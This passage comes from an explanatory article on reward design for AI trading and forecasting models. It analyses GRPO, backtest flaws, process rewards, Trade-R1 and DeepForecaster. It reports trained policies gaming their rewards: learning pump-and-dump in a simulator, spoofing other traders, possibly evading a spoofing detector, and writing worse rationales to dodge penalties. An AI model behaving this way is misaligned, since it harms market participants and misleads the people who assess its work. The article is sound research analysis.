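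A developer can estimate each share's exposures and reward only the return they don't explain, but errors in the estimates then become part of the reward. If a share's true $\beta$ is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.3, a 10% rise in the market leaves 2 percentage points of unearned reward, so the policy gains by choosing shares with such errors. A client who only wants exposure to momentum loses little, apart from paying for something a cheap fund could provide, but a developer who believes the model has learned to analyse companies is mistaken.

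### Losses that rarely appear

Some strategies earn small, steady gains in exchange for a rare large loss, as an insurer does. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in a period with probability 0.98 and loses 60% with probability 0.02. Its average return is

$$0.98 \times 1\% - 0.02 \times 60\% = -0.22\%.$$

The chance of no loss in twelve periods is $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%. In that case, twelve gains in a row produce a total return of 12.7%.

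Standard GRPO can favour this strategy even when the training data contain the right number of crashes. Suppose half of a group's rollouts follow it, the other half hold an asset that reliably earns 0.3%, and all of them face the same events. The risky rollouts score 0.35 points above the group's mean in a calm period and 30.15 points below it in a crash. Their average advantage is −0.26 points, so subtracting the mean discourages the strategy. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns the two results into +1 and −1. Because crashes are rare, the average becomes +0.96, which encourages the strategy. The division has the same effect on overconfident forecasts.

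Removing the division does not help if the record contains no crash. If each period is a month, a four-year record has about a 38% chance of containing none.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) studies how fund managers could exploit this problem. A manager with no skill can imitate a good record by placing fair bets that usually win a little and occasionally lose everything. To show an excess return of 10% a year, the manager needs a bet that wins with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. The chance of winning five years in a row is 62%. Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on their return histories alone. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions.

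Their theorem applies to a trained policy whose reward depends only on its returns. But unlike a fund's clients, the policy's developer can inspect every position. Calculating what the portfolio would lose in a crash can reveal a risk that has never caused a loss, but only if the developer thinks to test a crash that would trigger it.

### Faults in the backtest

*Agentic Trading* counted how often researchers reported the main backtest safeguards for 80 trading systems built on language models. They reported explicit transaction costs for only 47 systems, described how orders became trades for 47, and reported controls for survivorship bias for 48. Survivorship bias arises when a data set leaves out companies that later failed. Without controls for it, buying companies close to bankruptcy looks like an excellent strategy, because every such company in the data recovered.

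A small error in estimated trading costs can turn a profit into a loss. A strategy that trades once a day and gains 0.05% per trade before costs earns about 12.5% over 250 trading days, ignoring compounding. If each trade costs 0.1%, the strategy loses about 12.5% instead.

A less obvious problem is how backtests fill limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better. Some backtests fill an order whenever the market touches its price, but a real order waits in a queue and is more likely to reach the front when the price is about to move against the trader. A policy trained on such a backtest will learn to post many limit orders and collect profits on trades it would not have got in a real market.

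Replayed prices also do not respond to the policy's own orders, so a policy can appear to buy any quantity at the quoted price. Adding a formula for price impact fixes this but can create a new exploit. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market where a trade of size $v$ permanently moves the price in proportion to $|v|^{0.1}$. Buying one share 20 times raises the price by 20 units in total, while selling 20 shares at once lowers it by only $20^{0.1}$, or about 1.35 units. A trader can therefore drive the price up with many small purchases and sell everything at once near the top. Trades also incur a temporary cost that grows with their size, which keeps the most profitable version of this strategy small.

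Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes of 21 steps each and required it to finish with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last. In 1,000 test simulations, this strategy made a small, statistically significant profit at two low levels of price volatility. At a higher level, based on Microsoft's shares, neither this strategy nor the best ones they could calculate with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit. Noise can evidently make a profit hard to detect, whether it comes from an exploit or a good decision.

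The experiment is weaker evidence that a profit reward alone leads to this behaviour. Tsaknaki and colleagues set the reward for each step to $S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$, where $S_t$ is the price and $\kappa$ sets the temporary cost. This rewards the agent for buying, although buying uses up cash. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first. The reward therefore determined the direction of the early trades, and the rule about finishing with no shares determined that of the last trade.

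In a real market that responded this way, the strategy would be a form of manipulation called pump and dump. If the impact formula is wrong, the profit exists only in the simulator.

### Learning to manipulate other traders

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A spoofer who owns shares might place large buy orders, wait for other traders to raise their prices in response to the apparent demand, then sell the shares and cancel the orders. US law prohibits spoofing.

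*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent would learn to spoof from a reward based only on profit and trading costs. The simulated market had 1,010 other traders, including 10 fast ones that predicted prices from the balance of waiting orders. Byrd first trained a neural network to detect spoofing on examples from a hand-written spoofer. The network scored each sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1.

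A learning agent that could buy and sell immediately, but could not post waiting orders or cancel them, earned an average of $405 a day and never set off the detector. Agents that could do both averaged between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on order size. Their average detector score was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed spoofing policy and zero for a fixed honest one. Most of the money came from the fast traders. Byrd thinks the agents' rare, catastrophic losses occurred when orders meant as bluffs were accidentally filled.

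Byrd then multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by one minus the detector's score. The average score fell to 0.072, and the agent still earned $19,987 a day. When Byrd used the detector to steer the choice of actions instead of changing the reward, the score was 0.043 and the profit was $21,871.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the other traders' results give some reason to doubt this. The fast traders lost about $1,800 a day when the restricted agent was in the market and $84,000 to $86,000 a day when a guided agent was. The guided agents may have taken this money honestly or through a form of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method cannot inhibit such manipulation.

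Other simulations support the broader finding, although they don't replicate Byrd's experiment. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Shearer and colleagues trained an agent for profit and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, the legitimate business of offering to both buy and sell. Wang and Wellman studied this kind of evasion and found that spoofers could adapt to better detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they did so. Earlier work, such as *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), used reinforcement learning to analyse what encourages traders to spoof.

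These results depend on simulated traders who respond to the agent's orders. A language model trained on replayed prices cannot learn to spoof from its profits, because the recorded traders cannot react to its orders. It could learn to spoof in a live market or an interactive simulator. Byrd points out that a policy that spoofs without anyone intending it might break no rule, because US guidance says that reckless trading is not spoofing.

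### Rewards that adjust for risk

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. As a reward, it stops a policy from scoring better just by borrowing money to make the same bets larger. But large gains also count as risk, because they raise the standard deviation. Monthly returns of 1%, 3%, 1% and 3% have a ratio of 2 if the risk-free rate is zero. Raising the last return to 13% lowers the ratio to 0.90. A policy can therefore score better by giving up its largest gains, for instance by selling someone else the right to them.

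A drawdown penalty reduces the reward based on the portfolio's largest fall from a previous peak. It discourages visible losses, but its effect can weaken after a large early loss. Once a portfolio has fallen 20% from its peak and recovered, the policy can risk a later fall of 15% without further penalty, because the largest fall is still 20%.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) looked for a measure without such loopholes in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. Theirs resembles an average of the investor's satisfaction with each return, where losses hurt more than equal gains help. With a zero risk-free rate, it is

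$$\Theta = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+r_t)^{1-\rho}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of periods and $\rho$ sets the aversion to risk. Under their assumptions, a manager with no information cannot expect to raise this score by departing from the benchmark.

The table shows several measures of the strategy that usually gains 1% and occasionally loses 60%. The last row shows what happens if a developer caps every gain and loss at 5% to keep a few extreme results from dominating training.

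| Measure | Twelve periods with no loss | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | +1.00% | −0.22% |
| Sharpe ratio | no upper limit | −0.03 |
| Largest drawdown | 0% | at least 60% |
| Manipulation-proof measure, $\rho$ = 3 | +1.0% | −4.1% |
| Average return, capped at 5% | +1.00% | +0.88% |

The manipulation-proof measure shows the strategy's risk most clearly in the long run, because one 60% loss outweighs many gains. Over the twelve calm periods, however, the strategy scores as well as a safe 1% return, because no formula can account for a loss missing from the data. Capping rewards is worse than leaving them uncapped, because it makes a losing strategy look like a winning one however much data the developer collects. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where developers often cap rewards to keep training stable.

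### The labels of Trading-R1

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write investment reports on 12 large US companies and two index funds. Each report ends with a rating from strong sell to strong buy. They converted price movements into a "correct" rating for each day and based the reward on how close the model's rating came to it, rather than on profit.

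The conversion calculates returns over 3, 7 and 15 days from smoothed prices, divides each return by its own recent volatility, and combines the results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top 15% of the combined values become strong buys and the next 32% buys, followed by 38% holds, 12% sells and 3% strong sells. Dividing by volatility reduces the reward for picking shares just because they are volatile, and combining three periods makes the label depend less on any single day's price.

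These labels also have weaknesses. Every result in the worst 3% gets the same label, so a 60% fall counts no more than the mildest fall in that group. An asset that makes small, steady gains before a crash would look especially attractive because its recent volatility is low. The percentages apply to each asset separately, so a share that fell all year would still be labelled a buy or strong buy on 47% of days.

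Xiao and colleagues chose more buy labels than sell labels because shares in large US companies have tended to rise, and they acknowledge a "structural long bias". Their reward table gives 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength, and penalties of up to 2.25 for other mistakes. With their mix of labels, a model that always answers "buy" gets an average reward of −0.055, compared with −0.33 for "hold" and −0.92 for "sell". GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so training pushes an uninformed model towards "buy" even though the average reward for that answer is negative.

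The table also contradicts its description, which says that wrongly optimistic ratings get heavier penalties because markets fall faster than they rise. In the table, the penalty is 2.25 for a strong sell that should have been a strong buy, and 2.00 for the opposite mistake. If the rows and columns were swapped by mistake, "hold" becomes the best uninformed answer, at −0.175, just ahead of "buy" at −0.188.

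A more serious discrepancy is that the text describes labels based on future returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's smoothed price with the price 3, 7 or 15 days earlier. If the training code did the same, the labels reflect past returns. The model could often infer them from the recent prices in its prompt, and the reward would train it to follow momentum.

The published results don't show whether the model learned useful analysis from the reward. Xiao and colleagues tested it on June to August 2024 and describe those months as held out, but the training data run from January 2024 to May 2025, so the model could have learned from later dates which companies had done well. Trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, it earned 3.34%, more than the other language models in the comparison. The index rose about 7% over those three months, from 5,278 to 5,648. The model did not always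 hold a full position, so it may have taken less risk, but these results are little reason to prefer it to holding the fund.

*Learning to Trade Like an Expert* replaces market rewards in training with multiple-choice questions based on textbooks and historical markets. This removes the luck in each day's return, but the model is now rewarded for matching an answer key, which is a proxy for trading well. The developer still needs a trading test to find out whether matching the key leads to better trading.

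### A correct reward and a failing learner

A trained policy can lose money even when its reward is correct. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) separated reward faults from other causes by using a game with a known mathematical solution. A broker takes orders from one trader with private information and from other clients without any, then trades in the open market to control the resulting risk. The solution gives the best trading speed in every situation. Wong and Campajola replaced the broker with a policy trained by PPO.

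The reward was derived from the broker's true payoff, and the calculation was checked numerically. The reward excluded the part of each step's result that came from unpredictable price movements, which removes luck without changing which policy is best. A developer can do this in a simulator, where the random price movement is known, but not with real prices.

The best PPO policies came close to the known solution when the uninformed clients placed no orders. When those clients placed random orders, PPO's average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the solution. A version with memory did even worse, at −39.19. The same kinds of network could learn the right actions from examples supplied by Wong and Campajola, which suggests that the networks were large enough, although that check used the easier game.

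The critic, PPO's network for predicting future reward, appears to be part of the problem. It distinguished promising situations from poor ones, but when Wong and Campajola tested it on pairs of nearby trading speeds in the same situation, it ranked the better speed higher only 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. A policy improves through comparisons between actions, so a critic with this weakness provides little guidance.

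Changing the reward did not reliably help. Wong and Campajola used the known solution to add a bonus or penalty at every step, based on the change in the broker's prospects. On average, the new reward was highest for the best action and fell with the square of the distance from it. The ranking of complete policies stayed the same. The payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. When they instead multiplied every reward by 100, which also leaves the best policy unchanged, the payoff fell by about 29.

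Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO, which has no critic, to train a policy that bids for online advertising space within a budget. A simulator runs the same campaign 16 times, and GRPO compares the results. The policy won more clicks than methods that used a critic. However, it only adjusted a bidding rule that Safin and colleagues had already tuned, so the strong start may explain part of its success. Critics helped in the control tasks that de Oliveira and colleagues studied, so neither approach is best everywhere.

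Testing a training method on a solved game shows whether it can learn from a correct reward. If the method fails there, a better measure of risk is unlikely to make it work in a real market, where the reward is noisier and nobody knows the best action.

### When the market changes

A policy can learn the right rule for its training period and still lose money later because market conditions change. The reward was correct when the policy earned it, and the policy may not have exploited any flaw. Adding more history reduces the noise in the average return, but the older periods may resemble the future less.

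Momentum has reversed sharply in this way. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2016) reports that from March to May 2009, as the US market recovered from the financial crisis, the shares with the worst past returns rose 163% while the past winners rose only 8%. A policy that bought winners and bet against losers would have lost heavily, even if years of earlier rewards had supported its rule.

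Wong and Campajola measured the effect of a milder change in their broker game. They halved the trading cost but kept the policy found for the original cost. That policy earned 0.296, while the best policy for the new cost earned 0.530. When they instead raised the cost by half, the old policy earned −0.162 and the best policy earned −0.158. How much an outdated policy loses therefore depends heavily on which way conditions move.

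PPO then learned a correction to the old solution at the lower cost. All five training runs improved the payoff, but only by 0.005 on average, which closed 2.2% of the gap. PPO trained in a simulator that already had the new cost, whereas a developer in a real market has only the days since the change to learn from and may not yet know that anything has changed.

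## Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

When a profit is weak evidence that a decision was good, a developer can also score the reasoning behind it. This score, called a process reward, can distinguish careful study of a company from a lucky guess, but it is only as reliable as the human or model that does the scoring. The idea comes from mathematics, where people can check each step as well as the answer.

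### Process supervision in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on solutions written by people. The two versions got similar shares of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed so often that the ranges for these two figures overlap.

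Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final results it had learned from. This is probably because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns from many solutions averages out the lucky exceptions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps and trained a process reward model on them. The model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. On a set of 500 competition problems, the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with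 63.8% when the scores came from a reward model trained on final answers. They used the scores only to choose between finished solutions and did not train a policy to raise them, which is a harder test of a reward.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Later work on RLVR found that policies trained on outcomes still reach right answers through unsound reasoning. For example, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final answers. The model's success rate on AIME problems fell sharply when solutions counted only if their reasoning was also valid. More attempts per problem kept raising the ordinary success rate, but the stricter rate levelled off at around 64 attempts.

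*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) nevertheless found that such training increases the number of problems a model solves with sound reasoning, and that the increase begins early. The two findings are compatible, since sound reasoning can become more common while the model still reaches many correct answers through unsound reasoning.

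The *J* formula from earlier helps explain why outcome rewards favour sound reasoning in mathematics. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%, *J* is 0.70. For the trader whose good decisions made a profit 55% of the time and bad ones 50%, *J* was only 0.05, so outcome rewards still favour good decisions on average, but very weakly.

Written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each point and checking how much the model's answer probabilities changed. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether a second model gave the same answer with and without seeing the question.

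A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 40 tasks. Its reasoning came to have less influence on the answer on 19 tasks, and became less sufficient for a reader to reach the answer on 17. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. Adding the two measures to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy. This matters for any process reward because a judge assessing a rationale for buying a share may be scoring text that had no influence on the purchase.

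### Combining process and outcome scores

In mathematics, a process check can improve final answers too. *PRIME* (2026) combined the usual answer check with a check by a 120-billion-parameter model on whether the reasoning was consistent. Average accuracy rose from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence for process rewards because accuracy is measured against an answer key and does not depend on the checking model's assessment of the reasoning.

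*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simply combining a process reward model's scores with outcome rewards makes training unstable. Its method instead uses the process scores to filter the training data, keeping correct responses with well-supported steps and incorrect responses with poorly supported ones.

This filter works less well for markets. With the trader's success rates and equal numbers of good and bad decisions, even a perfect process score would disagree with the outcome 47.5% of the time, and the filter would discard those cases. The good decisions left in training would all be winners, so training would favour the volatile choices that produce the biggest wins, as it does when a model imitates only winners.

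Process reward models built for mathematics also transfer poorly to other work. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on agents that write code to analyse data. Using them to pick the best of several attempts worked no better than taking the most common answer. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The code ran without an error, but the zone was missing, and the reward model marked the step correct. In another, an agent guessed the name of a data column, got an error and learned from it, and the reward model penalised the attempt.

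Qiu and colleagues built a reward model that can run code to check a step and that distinguishes recoverable mistakes from fatal ones. Reinforcement learning with this model scored 78.73% and 64.84% on two data-analysis benchmarks, beating training on outcomes alone. In data analysis, a judge can inspect the files and rerun the code. Investment decisions are harder to verify because a judge can check the rationale against the news but cannot check the investment's expected value.

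### Checking a stock pick against the news

Sun and colleagues designed Trade-R1 around this kind of check. Each prompt contains about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and commentary. After the policy picks shares and explains its choice, a program finds every mention of the chosen companies in the prompt. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then selects the passages closest to what the policy wrote. A language model acting as judge gives three scores:

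- **Factuality:** whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- **Deduction:** whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- **Consistency:** whether the decision fits the evidence.

Their average, $s$, runs from 0 to 1. Retrieving evidence first cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time.

The retrieval step could conceal that a rationale is one-sided. If the rationale discusses only a company's rising sales, passages about sales will probably rank above a warning about its debts, and the judge may never receive the warning. The scores also don't measure investment value. Good news is often already reflected in a share's price, so a rationale can summarise the news accurately and draw a reasonable conclusion without giving any reason to expect an excess return.

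One output published by Sun and colleagues has correct facts but a weak argument. The prompt asked for distressed companies with new management. The model repeatedly wrote that the news mentioned no new management at the companies it was considering, then offered an earnings surprise as a possible sign of a turnaround.

### Two ways to add the judge's score

Sun and colleagues tried two rewards. The additive reward is $r + 2s$, where $r$ is the ten-day excess return after trading costs. The gated reward multiplies the return by a factor that depends on the judge's score:

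$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Better reasoning increases the reward for a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss. The table shows both rewards for returns of +5% and −5%, in percentage points.

| Return | Judge's score | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| +5 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| −5 | 0.2 | −4.6 | −9.0 |
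| −5 | 0.9 | −3.2 | −5.5 |

Both rewards can give different scores to two rollouts that buy the same share, one with better reasons than the other. If the share gains 5%, the gated reward gives 7.0 to the well-supported choice and 3.5 to the poorly supported one. If it loses 5%, the well-supported choice still scores 3.5 points higher. A return-only reward would score the two equally in both cases.

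When rollouts buy different shares, luck can still outweigh the judge's score, because the gated reward never ranks a losing pick above a winning one, however good the reasoning. For example, a poorly supported pick that gains 5% gets a gated reward of 3.5, while a well-supported one that loses 5% gets −5.5.

For the additive reward, the answer depends on the unit of $r$, which Sun and colleagues do not state. If they wrote a 5% return as 0.05, the poorly supported winner would get 0.45 and the well-supported loser 1.75, so the judge's score would dominate the reward. They chose the weight of 2 "to balance magnitudes", which makes more sense if $r$ is in percentage points.

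Sun and colleagues also tested the simpler product $r \times s$. Better reasoning then increases the penalty for a loss, so a policy can raise its reward by writing worse rationales for losing picks. The judge's scores averaged 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones, compared with 0.966 on losing picks under the gated reward. Sun and colleagues interpret the low scores on losing picks as the policy evading penalties. To do this, the policy would have to anticipate losses, which it could do by memorising dates that it saw repeatedly in training.

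### How the gated reward pays for volatility

A single formula covers both cases of the gated reward:

$$G(r,s) = 1.25\,r + (s-0.75)\,|r|$$

The first term is proportional to the return. The second depends on the size of the price movement, regardless of direction. It rewards volatility when $s$ is above 0.75 and penalizes it when $s$ is below 0.75.

A bet that gains or loses 5% with equal probability earns nothing on average, but at $s = 1$ its gated reward is +7.5% for a win and −5% for a loss, an average of +1.25%. For an equal-probability bet of plus or minus 10%, the average reward is +2.5%. A share that reliably beats the index by 1% would get only 1.5%, so the reward ranks the 10% bet above a dependable gain.

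GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove this preference if all the risky picks in a group win or lose together, but it does not do so in general. For example, if half of a large group takes independent fair bets of 10% and the other half takes the dependable 1%, the bets have a higher average advantage.

The untrained model already averaged 0.897 on Chinese shares, above the threshold of 0.75, so the reward gave a bonus for volatility from early in training, at least for typical rationales. The model trained with this reward had the deepest drawdown in the Chinese test, 12.04%, compared with 9.84% for the untrained model. But the additive reward has no such bonus and produced a drawdown of 11.97%, so this comparison does not show that the gate caused the extra risk.

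Sun and colleagues defend the gate by arguing that it halves the reward for a lucky profit with $s$ near zero, which cuts the variance of the noise by 75%. But it also halves the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The gate also doubles losses at that score, which quadruples their variance. For a fair bet of plus or minus 5%, the rewards for a win and a loss are 12.5 points apart at every value of $s$, compared with 10 points for the raw return, so the gate increases the variance by 56%.

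### Results in two markets

Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The results for the trained models are averages of five training runs.

| | Chinese return | Sharpe ratio | Judge's score | US return | Sharpe ratio | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
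| Market index | 17.91% | 3.313 | – | 10.43% | 2.415 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.60% | 2.791 | 0.897 | 16.90% | 2.181 | 0.774 |
| Return-only reward | 37.62% | 3.028 | 0.437 | 12.63% | 1.712 | 0.659 |
| Additive reward | 39.38% | 3.065 | 0.956 | 11.40% | 1.473 | 0.758 |
| Gated reward | 37.76% | 3.036 | 0.974 | 15.34% | 1.951 | 0.777 |

Training on returns alone cut the judge's score on Chinese stocks from 0.897 to 0.437 and raised the proportion of unsupported claims from 1.9% to 22.5%, while the policy kept making money. This supports the concern that outcome rewards leave reasoning unsound.

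The gated reward repaired the explanations, as measured by the judge, but earned almost exactly the same return on Chinese shares as the return-only reward. On US shares, its return was 2.7 percentage points higher but had a standard deviation of 4.29 points between runs, so five runs are too few to establish an advantage.

The untrained model earned more on US shares than any trained model. Its lead over the gated model is also within the variation between runs, but its leads of 4.3 and 5.5 points over the other two are harder to explain that way. The trained models therefore seem to have learned patterns from Chinese history that did not transfer. None of them matched either index's Sharpe ratio, so their higher returns came with disproportionately higher risk. All the runs also used the same four months of prices, so the variation between them leaves out most of the luck in the market.

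The judge's score is weak evidence of better reasoning because it was also part of the reward. A rise to 0.974 shows that the policy learned to satisfy this judge, which it could have done by reasoning better or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.543 on the Chinese test, far below the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's 0.897, which suggests that the score depends partly on style or format.

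The improvement also did not carry over to the US test, where the gated model scored 0.777 and the untrained model 0.774. The gated model made slightly more unsupported claims there, 8.0% compared with 6.9%. If training had taught a general habit of checking claims against evidence, we would expect some improvement on English-language news too.

The retrieval step had a larger measured effect than the choice between the rewards. When the judge read the whole prompt at once, the trained model's Chinese return was 26.45% instead of 37.76%, and its score from the judge was 0.807 instead of 0.974. That return is below the untrained model's, so training with a poor judge may be worse than no training.

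### A rubric that ignores the outcome

Trade-R1's reward still includes a market return, either as a multiplier or as an added term, so it still depends partly on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the outcome and trains DeepForecaster, an agent that searches the web and forecasts events, using only a judge's score of its research. This reward is available before the event happens, so training doesn't have to wait weeks for a result.

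The agent works in segments. When it finishes a line of inquiry, it writes a summary with its current probabilities, the evidence so far, a search history and a list of things to check. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the summary. Chai and colleagues call this step a fold. Folding keeps long searches from filling the model's context and gives the judge a manageable segment to score.

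The rubric has five parts:

- **Search:** whether the agent looks for information that could change the forecast, and stops when more searching adds little.
- **Evidence:** whether sources are reliable, current and independent of each other.
- **Inference:** whether the agent separates facts from assumptions and considers alternatives.
- **Probability:** whether the forecast and any changes to it have a defensible basis.
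- **History:** whether the summary preserves the evidence, including conflicting evidence, without distortion.

Each part has three criteria scored 0, 1 or 2. A segment's score, $U$, is the total divided by the maximum of 30, so a segment with 24 points gets 0.8. Any serious violation sets the reward to −1, regardless of $U$. Serious violations include invented facts, distorted summaries, forecasts of the wrong event or date, invalid probabilities and use of the actual outcome.

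This validity gate discourages fabrication only if the judge detects it often enough. Suppose inventing a source would raise a segment's score from 0.6 to 0.9 if undetected, but reduce it to −1 if detected. If the judge detects the invention with probability $d$, the average reward is $0.9(1-d) - d$, which exceeds 0.6 only when $d$ is below about 16%. The judge sees only the agent's record of its research, so it must detect inventions from that record alone.

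The judge's instructions forbid it to make its own forecast or guess the outcome. They also allow it to give full marks for an unchanged forecast if the agent found no reason to revise it. Without the second rule, the policy might learn to make pointless changes that make it look responsive to evidence.

### When a judge's score can replace an outcome

Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal process reward would give the same average update as the outcome with less noise. Let $R$ be the final reward, such as the negative Brier score, and let $V_k$ be its expected value given everything known before segment $k$. The ideal reward for the segment is the change in that expected value:

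$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k$$

An outcome-based update multiplies $R - V_k$ by $S_k$, the vector that makes the segment's actions more probable. The process-based update multiplies $r_k^*$ by the same vector. On average the two are equal, but the process-based update has a lower variance, by

$$E\left[\|S_k\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R \mid h_{k+1})\right],$$

where $h_{k+1}$ is the history up to the end of the segment. This is the noise from everything that happens afterwards, including the event itself.

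For example, suppose the expected Brier reward is −0.25 before a search. The search leads the agent to forecast 70%, which is the event's true probability, so the expected reward rises to −0.21. An ideal judge would give the search +0.04 every time. An outcome reward, measured from the same starting point, would give +0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it does not. Its average is also +0.04, but its standard deviation is 0.18, more than four times as large.

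The proof assumes that the judge's score equals the change in expected reward, a property Chai and colleagues call calibration. A judge would already have to be an excellent forecaster to measure this change reliably. Their rubric scores good practice, so a careful search can earn full marks even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. They describe calibration as a theoretical target and do not claim that their rubric meets it.

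They also show that an imperfect rubric can give a more accurate update than the outcome if its errors are small enough. But averaging over more data reduces the noise in outcomes, not the bias in a judge's scores. In the example, suppose the judge's score for this kind of search is always wrong by 0.02. It is much more accurate than one outcome, whose standard deviation is 0.18. The average of about 84 independent outcomes would be equally accurate, and the average of more would be better. The case for process rewards is therefore strongest where independent results are scarce, as in a short market history or a small set of important events.

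### Gains at each stage

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 4,730 research segments to teach it how to use folds. A judge had already removed examples with invented facts or other serious errors. They then trained the model with the rubric on 680 questions, using either PPO or GRPO. The table gives Brier scores on 126 Polymarket questions and 229 questions from ForecastBench, a live forecasting benchmark.

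| Version | Polymarket | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without folds | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with folds | 0.193 | – |
| Fine-tuned, with folds | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Fine-tuned, then rubric GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Fine-tuned, then rubric PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Rubric GRPO only, without folds | 0.162 | 0.179 |
| Rubric PPO only, without folds | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

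On Polymarket, the best version improved on the untrained model by 0.074. Folds account for 0.028 of this, fine-tuning for 0.031 and rubric training with PPO for 0.015. On ForecastBench, most of the improvement came from rubric training with PPO, which improved the score by 0.041 after folds and fine-tuning together had improved it by 0.006.

The Polymarket gain from rubric training totals about 1.9 Brier points across 126 questions, roughly the penalty for two confident mistakes. The ForecastBench gain totals about 9.4 points across 229 questions, so it is better evidence that rubric training helped. On a third benchmark, FutureX, PPO scored almost the same as the fine-tuned model, while GRPO beat it on both main scores.

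The results without folds make the pattern harder to interpret. Without folds, GRPO improved the untrained model's Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.162, as much as folds and fine-tuning did together, while PPO made it worse. With folds and fine-tuning, PPO worked much better than GRPO. Chai and colleagues conclude that scoring each segment separately makes rubric training more effective, but the versions with folds had also been fine-tuned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of segments.

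The experiments suggest that rubric training can improve forecasts. They do not compare it with outcome training on the same starting model and questions, with the same software, so they can't show that it works better than a Brier reward.

DeepForecaster's PPO version beat several much larger models. On Polymarket, it scored 0.147 against DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.153 (lower is better). The larger models did not have folds, which had improved the untrained Qwen model by 0.028, so the comparison measures the whole system and not just training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.205 at medium reasoning effort.

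Some of the improvement may also come from market prices. The rubric accepts market odds as evidence and rewards forecasts anchored to a base rate, a market price or an explicit scenario analysis. In one test question, the agent had to predict whether a television character would say "Leprechaun" in a particular episode. It began at 4%, then raised its forecast to 95% after finding that a central character was half-leprechaun and that traders thought the word likely. The character did say it. Both findings were useful, but the agent could use the traders' view without analysing the event itself.

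### Whether flawed reasoning makes worse forecasts

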